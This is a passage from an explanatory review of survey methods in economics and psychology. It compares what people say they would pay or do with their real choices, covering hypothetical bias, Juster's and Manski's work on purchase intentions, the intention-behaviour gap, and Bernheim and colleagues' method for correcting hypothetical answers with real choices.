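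Carson's most direct evidence comes from cases where researchers can estimate the same value from both surveys and behaviour. For example, how far people travel to a fishing site indicates what a visit is worth to them. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, survey estimates averaged 0.89 times those based on behaviour, and the correlation between them was 0.78. A few US surveys have also asked about proposals nearly identical to ones that voters later decided on, and their results were close to the actual vote.

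This is good evidence that some surveys get averages about right. But Carson acknowledges that published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers publish results that fit their expectations. Travel costs also measure only what a place is worth to its visitors. Researchers cannot use them to check passive use value, which made up most of the Exxon Valdez estimate, so the evidence is weakest for the values that policymakers most depend on surveys to estimate.

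The two sides disagree about what to do without such a check. Carson argues that leaving passive use out of an analysis amounts to valuing it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Hausman prefers "no number" to a survey estimate, and would leave the decision to legislators or base compensation on the cost of restoring the habitat. Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment in the Exxon Valdez case, and Hausman edited a volume of research that Exxon had sponsored. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, accuse Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively, but do not consider the debate settled in favour of surveys.

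The effect of consequentiality statements fits Carson and Groves's theory better than the idea that people answer arbitrarily. But it doesn't refute Hausman, because people could take more care over an answer and still construct it on the spot.

### Errors in averages and in rankings

A survey can get the average payment wrong and still rank people correctly, or vice versa. The table shows what four people would really pay and what they might say in two hypothetical surveys.

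| | Real payment | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Person B | $20 | $40 | $30 |
| Person C | $30 | $60 | $20 |
| Person D | $40 | $80 | $10 |
| Average | $25 | $50 | $25 |

In survey 1, everyone states twice what they really pay, so the average is too high but the ranking of people is correct, and halving the answers would correct all of them. Survey 2 has the right average but reverses the ranking. An observer who compared only the averages would trust survey 2, although it would mislead anyone trying to find out who wants the product most.

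The ratios in the reviews concern averages, so they do not show how well surveys rank people. Carson's correlation of 0.78 does not show this either, because it compares estimates for groups rather than individuals' answers.

Comparing yes-or-no answers between groups leaves the same uncertainty as the A-or-B example. Kanya and colleagues found that the odds of a yes were 2.37 times higher in hypothetical questions than in real ones. At those odds, if 30% of people really pay, about 50% say they would, and anywhere from 20% to 80% of people could be answering the hypothetical question wrongly. If researchers have both a hypothetical and a real answer from each of enough people, they can find the true percentage who answer wrongly and statistically correct other people's hypothetical answers.

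### When the average is right but the effect is wrong

Researchers often want to know how a change would affect people's choices, rather than how much people would pay on average. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that a hypothetical survey can have a small average bias and still be unreliable for measuring such effects. His example is an experiment on whether a sustainability label changes what people will pay for a food. Suppose half of each group saw the label and the results were as follows.

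| | Without label | With label | Average | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment | $3 | $4 | $3.50 | +$1 |
| Hypothetical payment | $4 | $3 | $3.50 | −$1 |

The averages match exactly, but the hypothetical experiment gets the direction of the label's effect wrong. In general, let D be 1 if a person sees the label and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the payment is hypothetical and 0 if it is real. The average payment in each cell is then

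α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS.

The average hypothetical bias is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who see the label, while the bias in the label's effect is β₃ alone. In the table, β₂ is 1, β₃ is −2 and half of people see the label, so the average bias is 1 − 2 × ½, or zero. To estimate β₃, an experiment has to vary the label as well as whether payments are real. People can also overstate by the same amount with and without the label, in which case the estimated effect of the label is correct.

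Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both whether choices were hypothetical and another feature of the choice. In one, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. They gave away 9.3 percentage points more of the money when the choice was hypothetical, but the effect of presenting the choice as giving their own money, rather than taking the stranger's, was 9.5 points lower. In another, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy yogurt when the choice was hypothetical, while the estimated effect of shopping in virtual reality differed by only 5 points between hypothetical and real choices.

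None of the three experiments found a statistically significant difference in effects at the 5% level. They were too imprecise to show how often hypothetical questions distort effects, so Fitzgerald's argument depends mainly on the algebra.

In a vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, people who said they wanted a vaccine were much more likely to get one, so their answers helped predict who would be vaccinated. But a donation-based incentive reduced stated willingness to get vaccinated and increased actual vaccinations, so a health department that relied on stated willingness would have rejected an incentive that worked.

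## Stated intentions compared with later behaviour

A *stated intention* is a person's prediction of what they will do later. An observer can check it by waiting, whereas a hypothetical payment concerns a situation that may never arise. People often fail to do what they said they would. Some misreported their intentions, but others reported them honestly before their circumstances changed.

### Car purchases in the 1960s

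In the early 1960s the US Census Bureau regularly asked households whether they planned to buy a car or other expensive goods in the coming months. Economists used the answers to forecast sales, with unimpressive results. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, explained why. If *p* is the share of households that intend to buy, *r* the share of these that do buy, and *s* the share of all other households that buy, the overall purchase rate is

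*x* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Suppose 10% of households intend to buy a car and 60% of those households buy one, as do 12% of the rest. The overall purchase rate is 6% plus 10.8%, or 16.8%. If the rate among households that don't intend to buy rises to 15%, the overall rate rises to 19.5%, even though the survey answers have not changed. Juster found that households that did not intend to buy made most of the purchases and accounted for most of the changes in sales over time.

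Juster suspected that people who answer yes or no are really reporting a probability. Someone with a 30% chance of buying a car will probably say no, as will someone with no chance. He also thought that some people answer with what they would like to do, so their "definitely" means they will buy if everything works out.

To test this, the Census Bureau asked its usual questions in July 1964, then returned a few days later to about 800 of the same households and asked people to rate their chance of buying on an eleven-point scale, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". In an earlier trial in Detroit, only the midpoint had a number beside it, and suspiciously many people chose it. This stopped once every point had a number. Everyone who had answered "don't know" to the intentions question gave a probability.

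The Bureau went back in January 1965 to find out what people had bought. The table shows which households made the 67 car purchases that Juster analysed.

| Households | Share of car purchases (%) |
|---|---|
| Would definitely or probably buy within six months | 19 |
| Would definitely, probably or maybe buy within twelve months | 37 |
| The same, plus those who didn't know | 52 |
| Gave a chance above zero of buying within six months | 58 |
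| Gave a chance above zero of buying within twelve months | 73 |
| Gave a chance above zero of buying within two years | 88 |

The lower rows include more purchases partly because they include more households. Better evidence comes from the 300 households that had said they did not intend to buy. Of the 180 that gave a zero chance for all three periods, 8 (4%) bought a car. Of the other 120, 24 (20%) did. The yes-or-no question had put all 300 in the same group.

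The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did. Once Juster knew a household's probability, its stated intention didn't improve the prediction. The results were less clear for appliances, where intentions still helped predict purchases. One possible reason is that some households overstated their probabilities for individual appliances. A household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances, each equally likely, should report 20% for each, but some may have reported 80%.

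### The most that a yes or no can reveal

Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, worked out how much an observer could learn from intentions if everyone forecast their own behaviour as well as possible. Let *s* now stand for everything a person knows when surveyed, and let *y* be 1 if they later act and 0 if not. In this best case, the person knows the true probability P(*y* = 1 | *s*) and says yes if it is at least one half.

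People who say yes may have different probabilities, but none is below one half, so at least half of them should act. By the same reasoning, at most half of those who say no should act. If a share *p* of people say yes, the fewest people act when exactly half of this group do and nobody else does. The most people act when everyone who said yes does, along with half of the rest. The share who act therefore satisfies

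*p*/2 ≤ P(*y* = 1) ≤ *p*/2 + 1/2.

If 30% say yes, between 15% and 65% will act. The range is 50 percentage points wide whatever share of people say yes, and surveying more people does not narrow it.

In Manski's simplest example, everyone in a population has a 51% chance of acting. Yes is therefore the best yes-or-no answer each person can give when asked whether they will act. Everyone says yes, but only 51% act, and an observer might wrongly conclude that nearly half of them had lied or misjudged themselves.

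In the 1970 National Fertility Survey, 40.5% of American women said they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more within five years. Demographers who compared the two figures tried to explain the shortfall, for example by suggesting that women had failed to foresee that times would be bad for having children. But the shortfall didn't need such an explanation, because with 40.5% saying yes, any figure from 20% to 70% would be compatible with perfect forecasting.

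In the best case, a person who says yes has a 50% to 100% chance of acting, and a person who says no has a 0% to 50% chance. The observer still learns more from this than they could about someone who chose B in the A-or-B example.

### Testing whether people forecast this well

The bounds rule out some results, so an observer can use them to check whether people do forecast that well. Manski did this with the fertility survey and a survey that asked members of the high school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing a year later. In the best case, every figure in the first column of the table would be at least 50% and every figure in the second at most 50%.

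| Behaviour | Did it after saying yes (%) | Did it after saying no (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working (men) | 80 | 42 |
| Taking academic courses (men) | 67 | 6 |
| Taking vocational courses (men) | 16 | 3 |
| Having more children within five years | 66 | 12 |
| Having the next child within two years | 41 | 29 |

The answers about vocational courses and about the timing of the next child fail the test. Good forecasters could fail it if an event such as a recession affected everyone at once. But Manski could not think of an event that would have kept five out of six of these men from taking vocational courses without affecting most of those who expected to take academic ones. He declined to guess at other explanations. One possibility is Juster's idea that people report what they would like to do.

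Passing the test is weak evidence of good forecasting, because the bounds are so wide that people could badly misjudge their chances and still stay within them.

### Asking for a percentage

If people report their chance of acting as a percentage, and forecast as well as possible, the average of their answers equals the share who will act. Suppose again that 30% of people would say yes when asked whether they will act. If each of them has an 80% chance of acting and everyone else has a 20% chance, 38% will act. If the chances are 60% and 5%, only 21.5% will. Asking for percentages distinguishes these two cases, even though the yes-or-no answers are the same.

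Adding an "uncertain" box does not achieve this unless the researcher knows what range of probabilities people mean by it. The same is true of verbal answers such as "not too likely" in the Pew question about electric cars.

The percentages people actually give are less accurate than the best case. In Juster's main experiment, the average stated chance of buying a car within six months was 12%, but 17% of households bought one. The true gap was probably larger, because strikes that autumn had made new cars scarce. In Detroit the figures were 17% and 22%. In both cases people understated how likely they were to buy, whereas hypothetical bias usually leads people to overstate it.

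Some of the error comes from the ends of the scale, where a household can be wrong in only one direction. Far more households reported no chance of buying than reported certainty, so even occasional mistakes at both ends would produce more unexpected purchases than missed ones and make the average reported chance too low. Among households that had no intention to buy and also gave a zero chance of buying in the next six months, 8% bought a car in that time.

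### Inferring preferences from stated chances

Manski points out that predicting what people will do and learning what they prefer may call for different questions. Suppose a voter will learn the results of a candidate's medical examination before the election. There is a 60% chance that the candidate is healthy, in which case the voter prefers her to her rival by 10 points. If she is ill, the voter prefers the rival by 30. When asked whom they expect to vote for, the voter should name the candidate, because she is probably healthy. But if the question is whom they would vote for today, without the results, they should name the rival, because the candidate's expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points.

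Most hypothetical choices resemble the second question, because people have to answer without some of the information they would have in a real choice. In *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, Blass, Lach and Manski (2010) instead asked people for the chance that they would choose each option, and used the answers to estimate how much people value a reliable electricity supply.

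The method turns the logit formula around. If someone reports a chance *q* of choosing option A over option B, the implied difference in value is

*v*(A) − *v*(B) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a household gives a 73% chance of choosing a more reliable supply if it costs £5 a month extra, and a 50% chance if it costs £10 extra. The implied differences in value between the two supplies are 1 and 0, so each extra pound lowers the value of the reliable supply by 0.2. At no extra cost the difference would be 2, so the household values the added reliability at £10 a month. A yes at £5 would have shown only that the household probably values it at more than £5.

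The formula gives infinite values for answers of 0% and 100%. Blass and colleagues therefore recommend an estimator based on medians, which stay the same however extreme the highest and lowest values are. It estimates the population's average preferences without assuming how preferences vary around that average.

A stated percentage is a person's own report of their uncertainty about future circumstances, which differs from a tendency to answer differently from day to day. This limits its use as a substitute for the repeated choices an observer would otherwise need when each person has made only one choice.

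According to *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities* (Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo, 2024), the median-based method can show how preferences differ between people only if each person answers more questions than there are preferences to estimate, which is rare. The paper's own method needs fewer answers but assumes a particular shape for the distribution of preferences.

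Kettlewell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question in an Australian survey about cars that run on alternative fuels. They randomly assigned people either to choose a car or to give the percentage chance of choosing each one. The results were broadly similar, but only the percentage answers showed that people disliked cars running on liquid petroleum gas, which fits how the market has developed since. This is encouraging, but it concerns one feature of the cars, and nobody checked what the respondents later bought.

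Stated probabilities can also help explain real choices. Someone may not buy flood insurance because they don't mind the risk of losing their belongings, or because they believe a flood is very unlikely. Manski (2004) concluded that economists cannot reliably analyse decisions under uncertainty from choices alone, and recommended combining data on choices with people's own estimates of the probabilities.

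### Following people from intention to action

Psychologists usually distinguish what people intend to do from what they expect to do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) defines an intention as an instruction that people give themselves, which includes how committed they are. Someone who sincerely intends to give up smoking but expects to fail might say yes when asked whether they intend to quit and no when asked whether they expect to. Manski's bounds apply only to the second answer.

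Sheeran (2002) synthesised 422 studies that measured people's intentions and then their behaviour, with 82,107 participants according to Prestwich (2015). The average correlation was 0.53, which psychologists regard as large. If half of people intended to act and half did act, this correlation would mean that 76.5% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 23.5% of the others. Nearly a quarter of people would therefore have done the opposite of what they intended. However, people who predicted their own behaviour as well as possible could still produce these figures, because most of those who intended to act did so and most of the others did not.

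Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap between intentions and behaviour to people who intend to act and then don't. The fertility survey fits this description. About 14% of all the women intended to have more children and did not, while 7% had more without intending to. Juster's car buyers show the reverse. About half of the households that said they would definitely or probably buy within six months did so, accounting for 13 purchases. Households that had not said this made the other 54. The difference probably reflects how many people have the intention. Few households plan to buy a car in any given six months, so even a low purchase rate among the rest produces more buyers.

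A correlation between intentions and behaviour does not show that changing someone's intention would change what they do. People who already exercise, for example, may intend to exercise but keep doing it out of habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36.

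If half of the untreated people intended to exercise and half did exercise, treatments of this size would raise the share who intended to exercise to about 75% and the share who did to about 64%. A health department that judged a campaign by its effect on intentions would overestimate its effect on behaviour. The treatments may also have affected behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people how to exercise. If so, the effect of intentions alone would be even smaller.

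Sheeran and Webb conclude that reporting the same intention on two occasions is the best sign that a person will act on it. Stable intentions have predicted behaviour up to six years later. As people gain some experience of a behaviour, their intentions become more stable and so predict it better. But once the behaviour becomes a habit, people follow it whatever they intend, and their intentions predict it less well.

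### False reports, new information and failures to act

Suppose three people say in January that they will join a gym by June, and none of them does. The first never meant to join and wanted to please the interviewer. The second meant to, but moved to a town without a gym. The third could have joined at any time but kept putting it off. A follow-up survey would record the same intention and the same behaviour for all three.

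The first person's answer is no evidence of their preferences. The second person's answer is still good evidence of what they would have chosen if they had not moved, and better evidence than their behaviour. The third person's answer conflicts with their behaviour, and the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption to decide which reflects what the person wants.

Asking all three again in May would help identify the second person, who would now say no, but the first and third might both still say yes. In *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, Sun and Morwitz present a model for forecasting purchases that allows for both kinds of error: systematic bias in reported intentions and changes in intentions over time.

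Failures like the third person's are common. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People could still forecast their behaviour accurately if they allowed for their own forgetfulness, but other evidence suggests that they do not allow for such things. Students underestimate how long their coursework will take, and people who set goals when calm or full tend to overlook how they will feel when upset or hungry.

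### When asking changes what people do

Comparing people's predictions with their later behaviour can mislead if asking for a prediction changes what they do. *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, by Morwitz and Fitzsimons, describes an experiment by Steven Sherman in which people overestimated how likely they were to do something socially desirable, but were more likely to do it than people who hadn't been asked. Suppose 50% of the people asked say they will volunteer and 30% do, compared with 10% of people who weren't asked. Following up the people asked would show that their predictions were 20 percentage points too high, but the same predictions would be 40 points too high for people who weren't asked.

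Estimates of how much asking people about their intentions changes their later behaviour have fallen. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 59%. The effect was larger for students and for easy or socially desirable behaviour. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 52%. Some of these trials asked about past behaviour or beliefs as well as intentions.

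That estimate may still be too high. The average effect was 0.09 in the 37 trials whose researchers had not published their plans in advance, but −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six whose researchers had. Those six trials included 59,053 people, most of them in a single trial about bowel cancer screening. Miles and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left unsuccessful trials unpublished. Asking people about their health behaviour probably changes it very little on average, although results varied more between trials than chance would explain.

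Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (1993) that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it, while asking repeatedly made people with low intentions less likely to buy. An observer who asks several times to see whether an intention is stable may therefore change the behaviour they want to predict.

Asking people about their intentions can also affect which option they choose. Morwitz and Fitzsimons offered 285 American students a choice of five unfamiliar Canadian chocolate bars, and asked some of the students beforehand how likely they were to try a Canadian bar. The question made students more likely to choose a bar if they had just explained why they liked it, and less likely if they had just explained why they disliked it.

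Effects like these can also make intentions look more informative than they are. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz, writing for the marketing website MarketingProfs, describe a way to measure this. They model how surveyed customers' intentions relate to their characteristics and past purchases, then use the model to predict intentions for both these customers and similar customers who were not surveyed. The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater among the surveyed customers.

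## Snack purchases and small loans: correcting hypothetical answers with real choices

People's inaccurate answers about what they would do can still be useful if the errors follow a regular pattern. Suppose 60% of people say they would buy a café's most popular sandwich, but only 35% do. For two less popular sandwiches, the figures are 40% and 25%, and 20% and 15%. In each case, the share who buy is half the share who say they would, plus five percentage points. If only 30% say they would buy the most popular sandwich at a higher price, the café can predict that 20% will. The predicted fall in demand is then 15 points, compared with a 30-point fall in the share who say they would buy.

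Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, develop this idea into a method for estimating how changing the setting would affect people's choices. The observer learns how hypothetical answers relate to real choices in the setting that occurred, then applies that relation to hypothetical answers about a setting that did not occur.

### How the correction works

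Suppose each good *j* has been on sale at only one of two prices. Let Wⱼ be 0 if that was the low price and 1 if it was the high price, and let Yⱼ be the share of people who bought the good. A survey asks other people about both prices, so the observer also knows Hⱼ(0) and Hⱼ(1), the shares who say they would buy at each price. In the simplest version of the method, the observer first fits a line relating real purchases to the answers about the price that buyers faced:

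Yⱼ = *a* + *b*Hⱼ(Wⱼ) + error.

The observer then uses this line to predict demand at both prices. The estimated average effect of the higher price is

*b*(H̄(1) − H̄(0)),

where H̄(1) and H̄(0) are averages over all the goods. In the café example, *a* is 5 points and *b* is 0.5. The constant *a* cancels when the observer subtracts one prediction from the other, so it does no harm if people overstate demand for everything by the same amount. The observer can also use several kinds of answers, such as hypothetical choices and ratings of how tempting each snack is, and give each its own weight.

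The method relies on four assumptions:

- *No hidden reasons for the price*: among goods with the same answers about a given price, those that sellers offered at that price would sell no better or worse there than the others.
- *Only the answers about that price matter*: once the observer knows the answers about one price, answers about the other do not improve the prediction.
- *A stable relation*: if 40% of people say they would buy one good at the low price and 40% say they would buy another at the high price, we should expect the two to have the same real sales.
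- *Overlap or linearity*: either the answers about the unobserved price fall within the range that the observer has already seen, or the relation continues as a straight line beyond it.

Bernheim and colleagues justify the first three by arguing that a setting affects choices only through people's motives, and that a good set of questions can capture those motives. An analyst would struggle to list everything that makes a Snickers bar appealing, but a survey respondent who sees a picture of one knows what it is like. The argument is weaker for complicated decisions. Someone buying a car reads reviews, takes test drives and talks to friends, and a survey can't reproduce all this.

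A stable relation between hypothetical answers and real choices is also doubtful for some frames. A default may work because people never get round to changing it, whereas a survey respondent has to give an answer. If employees gave the same answers about joining a pension plan under opt-in and opt-out, the method would predict no default effect, even at a firm like the one Madrian and Shea studied, where the real effect was large.

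A correction based on a single kind of answer also cannot fix an effect that has the wrong sign. When goods that are more popular in the survey also sell better, *b* is positive, so the corrected effect has the same direction as the hypothetical one. In the vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, the incentive increased vaccination even though it lowered stated willingness. The correction would have made the predicted fall larger or smaller, but would not have turned it into a rise unless answers to other questions had suggested one.

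In a later version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues allow the bias to differ between settings and offer variants for cases that do not meet their main conditions.

### An experiment with 189 snacks

Bernheim and colleagues tested the method in a laboratory at Stanford with 365 participants and 189 snacks. One group of 30 people made real choices about whether to buy each snack at 25 cents and at 75 cents. The experimenters picked one of each person's 378 choices at random and carried it out. If that choice was to buy, the person paid the price and got the snack during a half-hour wait in which they could eat nothing else.

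People might have treated every choice as hypothetical because each had such a small chance of counting. To check this, the experimenters gave another group five real choices mixed in with hypothetical ones, so each real choice had a one in five chance of counting. This group bought about as often as the first.

On average, 28% of people bought a snack at 25 cents and 20% did at 75 cents. The true effect of the higher price was therefore −7.5 percentage points, calculated before rounding.

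This effect would be harder to see in ordinary sales data, because each product usually has one price and sellers tend to charge more for products that people like. The researchers imitated such data by assigning each snack one price, with more highly valued snacks more likely to get the high one, and discarding the real choices made at the other price. They repeated this 10,001 times, and the table shows the median estimates.

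| Method | Estimated effect of the higher price (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Real choices at both prices | −7.5 |
| Comparing snacks sold at 75 cents with snacks sold at 25 cents | −2.5 |
| The same, adjusted for serving size and nutrients | −2.8 to −3.0 |
| Hypothetical choices at face value | −15.9 |
| Hypothetical choices after a cheap talk script | −18.8 |
| Counting only people "very likely" to buy | −12.9 |
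| Counting only people who think a peer is "very likely" to buy | −9.1 |
| Corrected, using ordinary hypothetical choices alone | −7.9 |
| Corrected, using several predictors | −7.1 to −8.1 |

Comparing snacks sold at different prices underestimated the effect of price by two thirds, because the expensive snacks were more popular to begin with. Adjusting for the snacks' physical characteristics hardly helped.

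Hypothetical choices more than doubled the estimated effect of price. People overstated their demand by nearly 7 points on average across the two prices, but the figures imply that they overstated it by about 11 points at the low price and only 3 at the high price. Fitzgerald describes this problem of bias that differs between settings.

The correction still worked because the overstatement depended on how many people said they would buy, and price had no separate effect on it. The corrected estimate of −7.9 is half the hypothetical effect of −15.9, so the line had a slope of about 0.5. A line with that slope fits both prices. When 39% of people say they would buy, about 28% do, and when 23% say so, about 20% do.

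Two of the alternative survey questions look better than the ordinary one in the table, but an observer without data on real choices could not have known which to trust. The question about peers came closest to the truth, but its answers correlated less with real demand (0.64, compared with 0.75 for ordinary hypothetical choices). Bernheim and colleagues suspect that people answered it more randomly, which shrank the difference in answers between the two prices and happened to bring it near the right number. When used as the only predictor, the peer question gave a corrected estimate of −4.7, the worst in this test.

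The method can also save money when experiments are possible. With randomly assigned prices, a simple comparison would have needed more than 800 snacks to be as precise as the corrected estimate was with 189. The corrected estimate had a small bias, but its total error was still lower.

Hypothetical answers predicted which snacks were popular better than they predicted which would lose the most buyers when the price rose. The correlation between hypothetical and real demand was 0.75 at a given price, but only 0.44 for the change in demand between the two prices. Part of the difference may be sampling error, since only 30 people made the real choices. The estimate is therefore more reliable for a shop that wants to know how a general price rise would affect sales than for one deciding which prices to raise.

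### Predicting demand at a price nobody has faced

The researchers also tested the method on data in which every snack had the same price. An observer cannot learn the effect of price by comparing snacks in these data, but can still learn how hypothetical answers relate to purchases at that price and apply this relationship to hypothetical answers about the other price.

| Predictors | All snacks seen at 75 cents | All snacks seen at 25 cents |
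|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hypothetical choices | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Hypothetical willingness to pay | −7.8 | −14.7 |
| Five combinations of several predictors | −7.7 to −9.3 | −7.3 to −14.0 |

The true effect is again −7.5. Every estimate was within two points of it when the observer saw only the high price, but five of the seven were too large by at least four points when the observer saw only the low price.

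The errors grew because the answers covered a wider range at 75 cents than at 25 cents. People named the most they would pay for each snack, and the researchers counted how many named at least the price. At 25 cents, at least half did so for nearly every snack. At 75 cents, the shares were much lower for many snacks but as high as at 25 cents for some. An observer who had seen only the 75-cent price therefore had examples of almost the whole range, while one who had seen only the 25-cent price had to guess what happens when fewer than half are willing to pay.

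The line predicted poorly in that part of the range. The estimates imply that for every 10-point fall in the share willing to pay, real purchases fell by about 5.5 points among snacks seen at 25 cents but only about 2.9 points among snacks seen at 75 cents. Raising the price lowered the share willing to pay by 26.6 points on average, so the 25-cent line predicted a 14.7-point fall in purchases and the 75-cent line a 7.8-point fall.

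An observer can check for overlap without knowing the truth, because the survey covers both prices. Here, the check would have given the observer a reason to use ordinary hypothetical choices, whose answers did overlap, instead of willingness to pay. Linearity is harder to check. The relation looked straight enough at 25 cents and bent only in the range the observer had not seen.

### Matched loans on a microfinance website

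The second test used a website where visitors read borrowers' profiles and lend them small amounts. For some loans, a sponsor matches whatever visitors contribute. Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know how much matching speeds up funding. Sponsors choose what kinds of borrower to support and tend to favour those who would attract lenders anyway, so matched loans should fill faster even if matching has no effect.

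To find the true effect, the researchers became sponsors themselves. For a period in late 2019, they arranged matching for every new loan of up to $1,000 whose identification number ended in zero. This gave 109 loans in the treatment group and 982 in the control group.

They then tried to recover the effect from the website's ordinary records and a survey. They took 200 unmatched and 100 matched loans and made a second version of each profile, adding or removing the matching notice. Each of 833 online workers rated 30 profiles. The workers predicted how quickly each loan would attract money, and received a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen prediction was right. They also rated how likely they and a typical user would be to lend $25. Finally, they picked ten of the 30 loans to support.

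The researchers measured funding speed in dollars a day, on a scale that behaves like a logarithm except near zero. An effect of 1.24 therefore means matched loans raised money about 3.5 times as fast. The last column of the table shows each estimate converted in the same way.

| Method | Effect of matching | Approximate change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1.24 | 3.5 times as fast |
| Comparing matched with unmatched loans | 2.55 | 13 times |
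| The same, adjusted for the borrower's gender, region and sector | 3.10 to 3.21 | 22 to 25 times |
| Corrected survey answers | 0.90 to 1.63 | 2.5 to 5 times |

The corrected estimates are much closer to the experimental result than the simple comparisons are, and none differs from it significantly. But the experiment's standard error was 0.33, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9, which means 1.8 to 6.6 times as fast. The test shows that the method removed most of a large error, but not how accurate the method is beyond that.

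The method also estimated the effect of matching on loans that other sponsors would have matched anyway, which the experiment could not do because these loans were matched in both groups. According to the survey-based estimates, matching raised funding speed by 0.23 to 0.69 for these loans, compared with 0.90 to 1.39 for loans that sponsors had passed over. The difference was statistically clear in one version of the analysis but not in the other. If the difference is real, the website could raise more money by steering sponsors towards less popular borrowers.

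### Predicting demand for goods rather than individual choices

In both tests, the method predicted how a group would respond to a snack or a loan profile, but it could not predict what any one person would choose, because nobody supplied both a real choice and a hypothetical answer.

Using separate groups avoids carryover and lets the observer combine questions that would interfere with each other if the same person answered them all. It also requires assuming that the survey respondents resemble the real choosers. The snack experiment met this condition by drawing both groups from the same pool of participants. The loan survey did not, because fewer than a quarter of the online workers had ever visited the website and only about 13% had lent money there.

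To deal with this, Bernheim and colleagues tried keeping only the answers of workers whose predictions had been accurate for other loans. After they removed the workers whose predictions tended to be backwards, the estimated effect of matching was between 1.25 and 1.6, still close to the experiment's 1.24. This version depends more on workers understanding lenders' tastes than on sharing them. Someone who would never lend to a stranger may still know which profiles attract lenders.

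The correction therefore still relies on a weaker form of preference homogeneity. People may want different things, but the method assumes that groups who give the same answers make the same choices on average. Suppose 40% of people in each of two towns say they would buy a snack, but 28% buy it in the first town and 38% in the second, where people exaggerate less. A correction learned in the first town would predict that 28% of people in the second would buy the snack, even if it worked for every snack in the first.

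The assumption is easiest to defend when the same population chooses every good, as in the two tests. Bernheim and colleagues think it may also be reasonable for large areas such as US states, but they advise against using the method when each observation comes from a different person. One person may do exactly what they say while another does only half of it, and an observer can't tell which is which after seeing each choose only once.

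### Correcting answers from the same people

Older *calibration* methods do start with individuals. Researchers ask people a hypothetical question, give the same people a real choice, and relate the size of each person's error to characteristics such as age and income. If older people overstate what they would pay by 20% and younger people by 60%, researchers can use the figure for each age group to correct the answers of others who faced only the hypothetical question.

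This approach allows for differences between people that the snack method ignores. But it does not show how the bias changes from one decision to another, which the snack method estimates. According to Bernheim and colleagues, List and Jason Shogren found that the bias depends on the context, so corrections for individuals do not transfer reliably. An earlier study by McKinley Blackburn, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström, which used only two goods, found mixed results on whether a correction carries over. Bernheim and colleagues also list as an open question how far the relation learned from snacks would apply to other decisions.

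*Joint estimation* fits one model to real and hypothetical choices together. It is useful when real choices contain little information about something that a survey can vary freely, such as the reliability of a train service. Researchers commonly assume that people give an option's features the same relative weights in both kinds of choice, even if one kind is more random than the other.

Suppose that in a survey, raising the fare by £1 lowers the log odds of taking the train by 0.4, and making the train reliable raises them by 0.8. In real choices, a £1 rise lowers the log odds by only 0.2, and reliability never varies. If people exaggerate both responses in the same proportion, reliability would raise the real log odds by 0.4, making it worth £2 to passengers. But people may exaggerate only their response to the fare, as participants did with snack prices. Reliability would then raise the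 real log odds by the full 0.8, making it worth £4. The data fit both explanations, so the estimated value of reliability depends on what the researcher assumes about the bias.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, note that most earlier work uses strong assumptions of this kind to link what people say they would choose with what they actually choose. Some researchers limit how much the preferences behind the two can differ, while others attribute the whole difference to mistaken information. Méango, Henry and colleagues include the snack method in this earlier work because it assumes that a change of setting affects real choices only through the answers people give.

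### Using answers to find comparable people

Méango and colleagues propose using stated answers without correcting them. The observer treats each person's answers as a description of that person, then compares the real choices of people who gave the same answers but ended up in different settings.

Suppose half of older workers are keen on their jobs. Among keen workers, 10% will be out of work in two years if they stay healthy and 20% if they fall ill. Among the others, the figures are 30% and 40%. Illness therefore raises the chance of being out of work by 10 points for everyone. But if 20% of keen workers and 40% of the others fall ill, the ill group will contain a larger share of people who were more likely to stop working anyway. Comparing all ill workers with all healthy ones would then give an effect of 14.8 points, rather than the correct 10 points found by comparing workers of the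 same type.

A survey can distinguish people who dislike their jobs from keen workers if the two groups answer differently, even if both exaggerate how illness would affect them. It fails if people who dislike their jobs want to seem industrious and so give the same answers as keen workers.

Formally, let D be 1 if someone is out of work, X their health and P their stated chances of working under good and poor health. The average chance of being out of work if everyone had health *x* is then

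μ(*x*) = E_P[ E(D | X = *x*, P) ].

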